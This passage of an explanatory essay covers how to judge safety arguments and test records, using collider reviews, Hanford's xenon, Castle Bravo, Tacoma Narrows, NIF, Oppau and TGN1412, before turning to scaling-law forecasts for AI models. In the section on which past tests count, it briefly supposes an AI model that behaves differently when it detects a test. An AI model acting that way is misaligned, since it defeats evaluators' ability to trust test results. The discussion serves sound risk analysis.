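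Allowing a 1 in 1,000 chance of error is reasonable. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper were scrutinised as closely as those in leading journals. They distinguish errors in the theory, in the model that applies it to the case, and in the calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was wrong because nobody then knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb left an important reaction out of their model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's used metric. The argument by Dar, De Rújula and Heinz took about 30 steps. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one would be about 0.3 per cent.

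In 2005 Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the collider reviews. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival would look the same to its inhabitants whether such disasters were impossible or common. They corrected for this with a model of when planets form, and still got a risk below 10⁻¹² a year. The reviews' conclusion held, but RHIC had by then been running for five years on a flawed argument.

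### Objections, independent arguments and outside review

When the estimated risk is one in a billion, a flaw in the safety argument could mean that the real risk is far higher. Ord and colleagues agree that the real risk could also be lower than the estimate, but the difference would be at most one in a billion.

P(X|not A) is harder to estimate. An error in a proof that something is safe does not make it dangerous, so the estimate has to rest on whatever other reasons there are to expect a catastrophe. For strangelets, the only reason was a speculative chain of conditions, each of which experts doubted for separate reasons, so the probability could be far below 1 in 1,000. For a uranium pile known to be close to criticality, it could be near 1. The formula is therefore most worrying when the mechanism of the disaster is known to work and only a calculated margin keeps it from starting.

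Ord and colleagues were less willing to assume a low figure for the LHC. They supposed that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the product P(X|not A)P(not A) then has to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be under 0.15 per cent. They claimed only that nobody had yet argued for a figure that low, not that the true figure was higher. The argument from failed conditions gives some support for such a low figure, but it is a judgement about physics and could itself be wrong.

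Some critics say that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to a similar objection, that a large enough imagined disaster could justify banning almost anything, by arguing that it hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny.

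The formula also applies to Ord and colleagues' own argument. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and readers should take the review's one in a billion at face value. The remaining 10 per cent chance that the risk is one in a million still brings the overall figure to about one in 10 million, a hundred times the review's estimate.

Adding a second argument that does not depend on the first can reduce this risk. Suppose each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and either one alone would be enough to rule the disaster out. If their flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. If disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening when both fail, the second term of the formula falls from one in a million to one in a billion. But if both arguments share an assumption that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, the second term cannot fall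 below about one in 10 million, and most of the benefit is lost. The LHC's staged argument about black holes is strong because the theory of evaporation and the survival of white dwarfs rest largely on different evidence. The bomb physicists had fewer independent checks. Their pessimistic assumptions made a single argument more robust, but most of it would have failed if they had missed a way for air to burn.

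Reviewers can also share a blind spot or a stake in the answer. Four of the five people who wrote the 2008 LHC review worked at CERN. Ord and colleagues recommend that one team assess the risk as objectively as it can, that another argue the danger is real, and that the two criticize each other's work over several rounds. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* is the kind of paper the second team might write. Kent wants experts with no stake in the experiment to take part, and wants society to agree on an acceptable risk well before anyone builds the machine, so that the people running it cannot choose a limit to fit their estimate.

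After outside criticism from Kent, the Brookhaven review was revised to remove the reassuring descriptions of its limits and to state that it was not meant to determine what risk was acceptable. By then the U.S. government had authorised the experiments, a decision that Kent understood to be based partly on the original version. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version.

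## Checking a prediction for effects the theory leaves out

The physicists who calculated that a nuclear bomb could not ignite the atmosphere admitted that air might burn in some way their equations left out. Air does not burn in any such way, but other developers' predictions have failed because their equations, though correct, left out a process that determined the result. Often that process was too weak to notice at small scale.

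### Xenon in the first Hanford reactor

B Reactor was the first of the 250-megawatt plutonium reactors that DuPont built at Hanford. Bankoff (2004) recalls in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* that its designers calculated the critical size from measurements at or near zero power. Their minimum of about 1,500 fuel channels was nearly right.

The reactor started up as predicted in September 1944, but within hours the chain reaction began to fade. The operators pulled the control rods further out until they had no more to pull, and the reactor shut down. Some hours later it recovered, ran for a while, and shut down again.

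The cause was xenon-135. About 6.5 per cent of uranium-235 fissions lead to it, mostly through a chain of decays. Fission produces tellurium-135, which turns into iodine-135 within a minute or so. The iodine absorbs few neutrons and decays into xenon-135 with a half-life of 6.6 hours. The xenon has a half-life of 9.1 hours, according to *In-situ gamma spectrometry measurements of time-dependent Xenon-135 inventory* (2013), and it absorbs neutrons more readily than any other known nucleus. Its effective target area for absorbing neutrons is about 2.6 million barns (one barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres).

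A xenon nucleus can either decay harmlessly into caesium or capture a neutron, which the chain reaction then loses. It decays at a fixed rate λ, about 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ per second. It captures neutrons at a rate σφ, where σ is its target area and φ is the neutron flux, the number of neutrons crossing each square centimetre per second. As *Determining Reactor Flux from Xenon-136 and Cesium-135 in Spent Fuel* (2012) explains, most of the xenon decays at low flux and most of it captures neutrons at high flux. Each fission releases about 2.4 neutrons, so once the xenon reaches a steady level it lowers k by roughly

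(0.065/2.4) × σφ/(λ + σφ)

For a reactor of B Reactor's size, with an average flux of about 5 trillion at full power, the formula gives these rough figures.

| Power | Share of xenon that captures a neutron | Fall in k |
|---|---|---|
| 200 watts | 0.00005% | 0.00000001 |
| 1 megawatt | 0.2% | 0.00007 |
| 10 megawatts | 2.4% | 0.0007 |
| 100 megawatts | 20% | 0.005 |
| 250 megawatts | 38% | 0.010 |

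The effect of xenon was far too small to detect at the 200 watts of Chicago Pile-1. At Hanford it was enough to stop the reactor, because a graphite reactor had a total surplus in k of only about 2 per cent, and the cooling water and aluminium tubes used up part of that. The 2 per cent figure comes from Dale Babcock, a DuPont chemist who worked on the design, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*. A short test would have missed the xenon even at full power, because it forms from slowly decaying iodine and only about a twentieth of the final amount is present after three hours.

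The delay also revealed the cause. In Web of Stories' *More detailed account of the Hanford problems. Fermi's agreement*, the physicist John Wheeler describes working out within a day that a harmless nucleus must be turning into a neutron-absorbing one, and that each must last several hours. On a wall chart of nuclei, only iodine and xenon fitted this description.

DuPont could fix the problem because it had built the reactor with 2,004 channels, 504 more than in the original design. Operators added fuel until the power held steady, with about 1,950 channels loaded, according to Bankoff. The reactor discharged its first irradiated fuel on Christmas Day 1944 and reached full power in February 1945.

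Accounts differ on why the extra channels were added. Bankoff credits the ordinary engineering habit of adding a third to the capacity. In Web of Stories' *That Xenon and Iodine Business*, Wheeler says the DuPont engineer George Graves added them after questioning him about what fission products might do. Babcock remembers arguing for them because small design changes kept using up neutrons. Weinberg (2004), replying to Bankoff, repeats a report that Fermi was the first to suggest the larger size. Hanford Works' *Calculation of xenon in a Hanford pile* (1952) confirms that the designers had allowed for a neutron-absorbing fission product without knowing which it would be. These accounts are mostly compatible, since none of them required anyone to foresee xenon. The extra channels took about 50 tons of uranium and, by Babcock's account, caused a week's delay. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan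 Project* notes that some scientists had complained that DuPont was too cautious.

Bankoff thinks the reactor would have been useless if the xenon had absorbed more neutrons than the spare fuel could make up for. Babcock guesses it would still have run at around 100 megawatts, and the table supports his guess, because xenon absorbs fewer neutrons at lower power.

Before the xenon was discovered, Wheeler and Babcock looked for signs of an absorber in the start-up and shutdown records of the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They found nothing, but the operators had not calibrated their instruments for such small changes in k. At the pilot reactor's design power of one megawatt, the formula gives a fall in k of roughly 0.0003, since its smaller core had a higher flux for the same power. Fermi's team at Chicago had measured a change of that size caused by opening a window, so a test for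 the xenon was feasible. Babcock chose not to press the operators for better measurements, and decades later he was still unsure whether that had been right.

### Lithium and fallout at Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the predicted yield as five to six megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons.

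The fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium. When a neutron hits a nucleus of lithium-6, the nucleus splits into helium and tritium, and tritium fuses easily with deuterium. Only 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6. The designers expected the rest, lithium-7, to be almost inert, which it is when the neutrons are slow. But the fusion of deuterium and tritium releases neutrons with an energy of 14 MeV, and a neutron with more than about 3 MeV can split lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron. The Nuclear Weapon Archive attributes the excess yield to this "tritium bonus". (*The Black Hole Case* describes a different and rarer reaction, in which lithium-7 loses a neutron and becomes lithium-6.)

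Physicists could probably have found this out in a laboratory. By 1954 they could make 14 MeV neutrons with a small accelerator, and could have aimed these at a sample of lithium-7. Even a careful test with the slower neutrons from a reactor would have shown little or nothing.

Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, dispute the usual story that the yield surprised everyone. The test's scientific staff had asked the designers to calculate an upper limit, "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations", and the actual yield of 15 megatons was within it. The task force used the most probable yield to protect equipment and the maximum yield to protect people. William Ogle, who commanded the scientists at the site, used his own, higher limit to set the distances for aircraft. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have prevented deaths in the explosion itself.

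The worst harm came from a second omission. Radioactive fallout reached Rongelap, Rongerik and Utirik atolls within hours and overexposed about 665 islanders. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that this would have happened at the predicted yield too, because the size of a mushroom cloud depends only weakly on the size of the bomb. Union, a seven-megaton test in the same series, produced a cloud of about the same height and width.

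Much of Bravo's debris came down quickly, on particles of pulverised coral. The forecasters had not adequately considered fallout from the stratosphere, the calm layer of air above the weather. They expected most of the debris to stay there, as fine volcanic dust can for months. A 10.4-megaton test called Mike had seemed to support this expectation in 1952, because it left puzzlingly little contamination, as if most of its debris had vanished into the upper atmosphere.

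Extrapolating from a small test didn't reveal the danger either. Navy scientists had scaled up the fallout pattern from a 1.1-kiloton explosion in the Nevada desert, and their prediction put the inhabited atolls well outside the dangerous area. When the calculation was repeated afterwards with Bravo's true yield, more than 13,000 times that of the Nevada explosion, the atolls were still outside it. A better test would have been to find out where Mike's debris had gone. Monitoring had concentrated on islands, so collectors floating on the open sea might have shown whether the missing debris was really still in the air.

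### Wind on a moving bridge

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington state opened in July 1940 and collapsed on 7 November. The original plan called for trusses 25 feet deep to stiffen the deck, but the engineer Leon Moisseiff replaced them with solid girders 8 feet deep, which saved money. Engineers Ireland's *A cautionary tale* describes the theory behind the change, that the main cables would absorb up to half of the wind's steady sideways push (the static wind pressure). For beams with the same amount of steel along their top and bottom edges, resistance to bending grows with the square of their depth. By that rule, the girders would have been about a tenth as stiff as the trusses.

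The calculation was sound for the forces it covered. The official report, *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941), found the bridge well designed to resist all the static forces, including wind, that engineers usually considered (quoted in Structure magazine's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*). The report attributed the failure to excessive flexibility. It also found that the solid girders and deck had acted like an aerofoil, according to the Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*.

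The missing process was flutter, in which the deck's motion drew energy from the wind, as can happen with an aircraft wing. In the simplest model, the structure damps the motion at a rate c, and the wind amplifies it at a rate aU, where U is the wind speed and a depends on the deck's shape. The net damping is c − aU, so vibrations grow once U exceeds c/a. That threshold does not depend on the bridge's strength, so making the bridge strong enough for a much higher static load would not have raised it.

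Engineers had seen wind destroy suspension bridges before. Excell's *This week in 1941* quotes the magazine *The Engineer*'s explanation that nobody had realised the forces that wrecked lighter and shorter bridges would affect one so large. The engineers assumed the bridge's size would protect it, and overlooked how much they had reduced its stiffness.

A scale model in a wind tunnel revealed the problem, but only after the bridge had opened. Bridge Masters' *Tacoma Narrows Bridge* reports that tests at a university led to proposals to either drill holes in the girders to let the wind through or add panels to make the deck more streamlined. Officials rejected the holes because they were irreversible and chose the panels, but the bridge collapsed before anyone could install them.

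### Fusion that failed to ignite

The same kind of failure occurred at the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a project with far better computers at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California. NIF's lasers heat the inside of a small metal can, whose walls give off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the surface of a capsule in the can, and the recoil crushes the deuterium and tritium inside until they fuse. The helium nuclei from each fusion then heat the remaining fuel, which makes it fuse faster. Ignition is the threshold at which this heating exceeds the energy losses, and NIF's usual test for it is whether the fuel releases more energy than the lasers delivered.

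Computer models developed over many years of experiments on smaller lasers predicted that a 1.8-megajoule laser pulse would achieve ignition, according to Laser Focus World's *Will NIF number nuclear fusion among its accomplishments?*. *Progress towards ignition on the National Ignition Facility* gives the goal as a gain of about 5 to 10, so a full-power shot should have released roughly 9 to 18 megajoules. When the campaign ended in September 2012, the best shots had released about 2.5 kilojoules, thousands of times less.

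Some of the models' errors were smaller. Livermore's two-dimensional simulations of individual shots usually gave five to ten times the measured yield, a discrepancy that Clark, Eder and colleagues call significant in *Progress in modelling ignition implosion experiments on the National Ignition Facility*. *Status and Plans of the National Ignition Campaign* (2012) estimated that about five times the yield would have been enough for the helium to become the main source of heating. Moderate errors in the implosion kept the fuel below this threshold, and almost all of the expected energy depended on crossing it.

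The campaign's scientists measured progress by scoring each shot on an index, ITFX, that depended on the same models. A score of 1 marked the expected threshold, and the best shots reached about 0.1. The National Academies report *An Assessment of the Prospects for Inertial Fusion Energy* (2013) explains that the laboratory had derived the index by fitting hundreds of simulations. Any error in where the simulations placed the threshold would therefore carry over to the index.

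A Department of Energy review in 2012 found that the laser and its operation were not to blame. Less of the laser's energy reached the capsule than the codes had predicted. The capsule's surface also blew off differently, driving the implosion too slowly, and capsule material mixed into the fuel and cooled it. The physicists knew about all of these processes, but the codes represented them too crudely or left out imperfections that set them off. The National Research Council had already warned in its *Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1997) that existing codes could not calculate all the physics together in three dimensions.

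Researchers then used experiments to correct the codes one effect at a time. They measured the timing of shock waves, the shape of the implosion and the amount of mixing, and traced part of the damage to the thin membrane that held the capsule in place. Osolin (2015), in *New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies*, reports that adding the newly identified effects greatly narrowed the gap between simulation and measurement. The models eventually predicted new shots too, which is harder than explaining old ones. Before the shot of 5 December 2022, a forecast that combined simulations with data from earlier shots put the chance of ignition above 70 per cent. The lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15, achieving ignition ten years late with a yield about a third of the low end of the original goal.

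No smaller test could have settled the question, because Livermore's previous laser, Nova, delivered only tens of kilojoules, and its experiments could check parts of the codes but not a full implosion. NIF itself was the feasible test, and the physicists could tolerate hundreds of failures there.

### A checklist for omitted effects

Developers can begin by *listing the processes that the calculation neglects*. DuPont assigned Wheeler to think of everything that might go wrong in the reactor. He could not name xenon-135, but his list included "a fission product that absorbs neutrons", which was specific enough for Graves to act on. A list of everything in the Bravo bomb would have included lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium. But the designers already knew it was there and thought they knew what it did, so a list alone would not have prevented their mistake. A list also cannot include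 a process that nobody has imagined.

Most entries on such a list will be harmless, so the next step is to ask which of them grow with scale. For xenon, a line of algebra shows that the effect grows in proportion to power and then levels off. For Bravo, developers would get the wrong answer if they took "scale" to mean the size of the bomb, because lithium-7 reacted because of the energy of the neutrons. Developers therefore have to ask about every quantity that will go outside its tested range. At Tacoma, that would have included the depth of the girders. This check still fails when people are confident of a wrong answer, as bridge engineers were when they assumed that wind mattered less to large bridges.

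They should then *test the assumptions that the answer depends on* by setting each one to its worst plausible value and seeing how much the result changes. Treating lithium-7 as reactive would have greatly changed Bravo's predicted yield, which was reason enough to measure its reactivity. At Hanford, Wheeler similarly calculated that a fission product would cause serious trouble only if its target area exceeded about 150,000 barns. The largest then known was about 50,000, so the design seemed to have a threefold margin, but xenon's target area was about 17 times the limit. A worst case drawn from past experience can be far too mild. Even if every assumption passes its own test, the combination can fail, as it did at NIF.

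Recording a prediction before each step makes the step a test of the theory. At Chicago, this exposed a small underestimate of k, and at NIF it showed year after year how much physics the codes still lacked. The practice is less useful when a single step is large enough to reach the danger, as with Bravo, whose designers learned about lithium-7 from the explosion. A correct prediction can also be falsely reassuring, because it covers only the processes active in that step. B Reactor went critical almost exactly where the designers had calculated, but xenon shut it down hours later.

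A result that is safer than expected deserves as much investigation as one that is more dangerous. Mike's yield was close to the prediction, but its fallout was far lighter than the planners had feared. They took this as a sign that fallout was less dangerous than they had thought, when they could have taken it as a sign that they did not understand fallout.

The last precaution is to *keep a margin for the unknown*, the only one that can protect against a process nobody has thought of. The margin has to be in the right physical quantity and the right direction. Extra fuel in Hanford's spare channels made up for lost neutrons, but it would have made things worse if the unknown process had added neutrons. The operators would then have needed more absorbers. The Tacoma bridge's strength gave it a margin against static wind but did not protect it from flutter. Bravo's upper limit on yield protected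 people from the blast, but not from fallout.

Nobody can calculate how wide a safety margin to leave for effects the theory omits, so the margin is easy to cut when money is short. Before the Mike test in 1952, the task force moved everyone off Eniwetok, the test atoll, and put the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, aboard a ship. For the 1954 series, its planners decided to avoid evacuations, partly because Mike had left so little contamination and partly because of budget cuts. Evacuating Rongelap and its neighbours before the Bravo test that year would have protected the islanders, even though nobody yet understood how debris fell from the stratosphere.

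## Judging how much a record of safe tests proves

Statisticians have a simple way to calculate how much a record of safe tests can prove, but it is valid only while the conditions stay the same. People whose technology has worked safely so far may be tempted to relax, as the planners of the Bikini tests were after the Mike test.

### The rule of three

Suppose each trial has the same probability p of ending in failure, and no trial affects the next. The chance that n trials in a row all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value left satisfies

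(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n trials produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) calls this the Rule of Three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have performed an operation more than 30 times without a disastrous complication. After 100 such operations, a surgeon can rule out a rate above 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The approximation fails for very small n, but the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), still works. It shows that a single clean trial, like the one before Bikini, rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent.

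To show that a failure rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million trials without a failure. At one trial a day, that would take about 8,200 years. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 4.7 million. With only 100 trials, a system that fails once in 1,000, a thousand times the allowed rate, would still pass without a failure about nine times out of ten.

The bound is only an upper limit, so the true risk may be far lower or even zero. A best estimate depends on what the tester believed before testing. If every value of p seemed equally likely then, the estimated chance of failure on the next trial after 1,000 clean ones is 1 in 1,002. Another common starting assumption gives about half that.

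### Standards that testing cannot reach

Some industries need failure rates far below one in a million. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy of a program that just met this standard would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. Under the 3/n rule, showing that the program meets the standard would take three times as long, without a single failure.

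Developers can test a program until it fails, fix the bug and repeat, then extrapolate the falling failure rate, but this can still take impractically long. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate per input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent as testers removed the first few bugs. If that trend continued until the program met the standard, testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

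Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in 10 billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and failures coincided far more often than they would have if they were independent. If two of the three versions actually fail together once in 10 million hours, joint failures are about 300 times as frequent as calculated, yet a century of testing would have a better than 90 per cent chance of revealing none.

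Testing can reach such standards when tests run much faster than the system does in normal use. For a program that handles one input a day, a tester who can run ten inputs a second would expect to wait about 16 months for a failure. Aircraft controls process ten or more inputs a second in normal use, so testers cannot save much time that way.

Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* also concludes that only claims of fairly modest reliability have scientific support. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the international standard for safety software highly recommends statistical testing at the strictest safety level, even though, according to another part, such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The developer therefore has to accept a weaker requirement or rely partly on reasoning about how the system works.

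Every figure so far also assumes that p stays the same. T2 Laboratories' 133 clean batches at the larger size, for instance, were evidence about the next batch only if the cooling kept working.

### More than 20,000 safe blasts at Oppau

The German company BASF made a fertiliser at Oppau from equal weights of ammonium nitrate, which can explode, and ammonium sulfate, which cannot. The mixture set so hard in storage that workers used explosives to break it up.

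BASF's chemists had tested whether this was safe by setting off detonators in 10-gram samples inside lead blocks and measuring how much the cavity grew (Kristensen, 2016, *A factual clarification and chemical-technical reassessment of the 1921 Oppau explosion disaster*). The 50:50 mixture enlarged it by 3 cubic centimetres, a 60:40 mixture by 35 to 39, and pure ammonium nitrate by about 150. They concluded that the mixture had little or no explosive power below about 60 per cent nitrate, which left a margin of ten percentage points.

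By September 1921 the factory's managers estimated that workers had fired 20,000 to 30,000 shots without an accident. On the morning of 21 September, probably at the first shot of the day, part of the fertiliser in silo 110 exploded. A larger explosion followed four seconds later. The official count was 559 people dead or missing and 1,977 wounded.

The fertiliser in that silo differed from the material workers had blasted for most of those years. In the winter of 1920–21 BASF had stopped cooling and drying it in channels with mixing screws and begun spraying it through a nozzle with compressed air, which produced a light, snow-like powder. From late April the company sprayed it directly into silo 110, and at the end of May it fixed the nozzle in one position. Most of the spray fell through openings onto a conveyor belt, but some built up into a wall around the openings, and fine dust settled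 everywhere else. After a hot, dry summer, this material held about 2 per cent moisture, compared with about 4 per cent in the spring.

The strength of the safety record therefore depends on which blasts count as similar.

| Blasts counted | Clean blasts before the disaster | 95% upper bound on the risk per blast |
|---|---|---|
| All fertiliser at Oppau | at least 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Spray-dried fertiliser in silo 110 | about 120 | 2.5% |
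| Fertiliser sprayed there after May 1921 | about 13 | 21% |

Most of the clean record came from the older material. For the fertiliser that exploded, it consisted of one afternoon's work.

German investigators later found that the mixture exploded more readily when it was loosely packed. When they filled iron containers with a 50:50 mixture at a density of 0.75 grams per cubic centimetre and set off a strong charge inside, nearly all of the mixture exploded. A mixture with 65 per cent nitrate became almost inert above a density of about 1.2. British investigators packed their samples densely, believing that this would make an explosion more likely, and concluded that the salt "cannot propagate a detonation even for short distances".

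In the 1940s, physicists developed the modern explanation that a shock squeezes and heats the tiny pockets of gas in a porous material, and the reaction spreads from these hot spots. In 1921 most explosives experts did not know that a material's physical condition could matter so much. BASF's samples may also have been too small to sustain a detonation. A detonation dies out in a charge narrower than its *critical diameter*, which can be 10 centimetres or more for materials containing ammonium nitrate. The cavity in the lead block was 2.5 centimetres wide, although its walls would have made detonation somewhat easier.

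The composition may have changed as well. Spraying can separate the two salts, and dust from spray chambers elsewhere in the factory contained up to 75 per cent nitrate. BASF tested the powder left in silo 110 for moisture but never for nitrogen, and the powder that exploded could not be tested. Scattered samples from the silo did have the correct composition. Kristensen considers porosity perhaps the most important single cause but leaves open whether there was excess nitrate. BASF's *100th anniversary of the Oppau explosion* also points to the physical changes caused by spray-drying, whereas the German parliament's committee concluded that nobody could reliably determine the cause.

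### A dose that monkeys had tolerated

TGN1412 was an antibody that activated T cells, a type of immune cell, by binding to the CD28 receptor on their surface. Its developer, TeGenero, hoped to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases with it. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight every week for four weeks. The first human volunteers received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, one five-hundredth of that dose.

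*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) describes a trial in London on 13 March 2006 in which six men received the drug and two a placebo, with ten minutes between infusions. Severe headaches typically began about an hour after infusion. Within 12 to 16 hours, all six men given the drug were critically ill with damaged lungs and failing kidneys, because their immune systems had released large amounts of inflammatory signals called cytokines. They all survived, one after 21 days in intensive care. According to Attarwala (2010), in *TGN1412*, the first volunteer was already showing symptoms when the last received his infusion. Waiting a day after dosing the first man would probably have spared the others.

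*Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* reports that the outer part of the monkeys' receptor was identical to the human one in all 25 monkeys examined, though some scientists had suspected a slight difference. The drug also bound to it about equally well, yet the monkeys' T cells did not respond. In humans, CD4+ effector memory T cells, which can release cytokines rapidly, carry the receptor, CD28. The same cells in the test monkeys lack it, which probably explains the different response. *Living in LALA land* adds that activation also depended on other receptors, which bind the antibody's opposite end, and that scientists seem to have underestimated their role.

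The 500-fold margin was also much narrower than it looked. If C is the drug's concentration and K is the concentration at which it occupies half the receptors, the share it occupies is

C/(C + K)

A British expert group calculated that the first human dose occupied about 90 per cent of the CD28 receptors, which corresponds to C = 9K. A dose 500 times larger raises C to 4,500K but occupies only 99.98 per cent. A later laboratory measurement gave a human figure of 45 to 80 per cent, and even then the larger dose would occupy at most about twice as many receptors. A dose 81 times smaller than the first human dose would have reduced occupancy from 90 to 10 per cent.

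TeGenero had chosen its starting dose by working down from the highest dose that did no visible harm to monkeys. For high-risk drugs, developers now also use human cells and receptor occupancy to estimate the lowest dose likely to have any effect in humans, and they start from there. Attarwala writes that TeGenero had considered this minimal effect too, but that is hard to reconcile with a dose that occupied so many receptors. Applied Clinical Trials reported that the expert group also called for independent scientific advice before high-risk trials and for access to other companies' unpublished results.

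The condition that changes can be the length of treatment. In an earlier trial of fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, 43 patients took it for two or four weeks with no apparent liver damage. In the next trial, a patient's liver began to fail in the thirteenth week. The doctors stopped the drug, but seven more patients developed severe liver damage, and five people died. Attarwala notes that animals had tolerated doses a hundred times higher. By the 3/n rule, the results from the 43 patients put an upper bound of 7 per cent on the risk of a short course, but no bound on the risk of a three-month course.

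### The safety test at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, the crew of Chernobyl's fourth reactor, in Soviet Ukraine, were testing a safety measure that would use the turbine, as it slowed down after a power cut, to run the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. Similar tests at the station in 1982, 1984 and 1985 had produced no useful results but had not damaged a reactor.

The plan called for at least 700 megawatts of heat. During the preparations the power dropped almost to zero, and xenon, the neutron absorber that had stopped the first Hanford reactor, built up in the fuel. The operators withdrew most of the control rods to compensate. They got the power back to only about 200 megawatts, 6 per cent of the maximum, and went ahead with the test anyway.

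At that power the reactor's feedbacks were dangerous. Graphite slowed its neutrons, while the cooling water mainly absorbed them, so k rose when the water boiled. At high power, this effect was outweighed by the fuel capturing more neutrons as it got hotter. At low power it was not, so a rise in power increased k, which raised the power further. The control rods added to the danger because they had graphite sections below the absorber. As a fully withdrawn rod moved in, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core and raised k there. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded.

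Long experience at high power gave no evidence about how the reactor would behave at low power, where the overall feedback had the opposite sign. Soviet physicists already knew about the boiling effect and had measured the control-rod effect during start-up tests in 1983. But the planners treated the turbine test as mainly electrical and never had its effect on the reactor properly analysed.

### The chain reaction that could not happen

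J. Harrington's 1940 *Scientific American* article "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen" described a French experiment in which a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium under water died out because most of the neutrons were too fast. The French physicists warned that the result might hold only under their experimental conditions. Harrington reported that most scientists thought it "very likely true in general", but Chicago Pile-1 achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction two years later.

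Anders Sandberg, a co-author of *Probing the Improbable*, analyses the mistake in *Don't Worry*. He thinks evidence that something cannot happen under known conditions is reassuring only if the conditions cannot change, the result extrapolates smoothly, or the impossibility is relevant to the actual risk. The 1940 argument failed the first two criteria. Engineers could change the conditions by slowing the neutrons with graphite or by using plutonium, which fast neutrons split readily. The result from a chain that died out also could not be extrapolated smoothly, because chain reactions behave differently once k passes 1.

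Sandberg offers the three conditions as alternatives, but the third is better understood as an extra requirement. A permanent impossibility gives no protection if the danger can arise by another route. Sandberg's example is the claim that AI systems will always hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact. Even if this is true, it does not make them safe, since people with false beliefs can also be dangerous. Sandberg finds the original mistake in arguments that AI is too unreliable to improve itself, so any chain reaction of improvements must die out. These arguments are based on the reliability of existing systems, which developers can change.

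### Which past tests count

Testers need a theory of the mechanism to decide which differences between trials they can ignore. No two trials are alike in every respect, so n would never get beyond 1 if every difference reset the count. But if testers could ignore all differences, the 20,000 blasts at Oppau would have counted as tests of any fertiliser BASF chose to make. If an AI model behaves differently when it detects a test, testers can't ignore the difference between testing and real use.

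As with the collider reviews, most of the risk can come from the chance that the theory is wrong. Suppose BASF's chemists had thought there was a 5 per cent chance that spray-drying made the fertiliser explosive, and that if it did, each blast would have a 1 in 10 chance of setting it off. The risk from the next blast would have been at least 0.5 per cent, over 30 times the upper bound from the full record. Another 20,000 clean blasts on the old fertiliser would not have reduced that risk, but 30 clean blasts on the new fertiliser would have cut the chance that it was explosive from 5 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

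BASF could have carried out those thirty blasts on small heaps far from the factory and the town. But its chemists would have learned nothing from them unless the heaps were as loose and dry as the powder in the silo and wide enough to sustain a detonation, and in 1921 hardly anyone knew that density, moisture and width mattered.

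## Predicting what a larger AI model will be able to do

Before a large training run, AI developers are in a similar position to BASF's chemists, who did not know which properties of their fertiliser mattered. Developers can be fairly sure that the new model will predict text better than the last one, but they do not know which new abilities it will gain. They can usually afford only one run at the largest size, so they train many small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the largest size.

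### From compute to loss, and from loss to task scores

A language model reads and writes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining it learns to predict the next token. The pretraining loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Forecasters usually fit a scaling law to small runs to predict the loss of a larger model, then fit a second curve that converts loss into a score on a task.

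The standard scaling law, as *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) sets it out, is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

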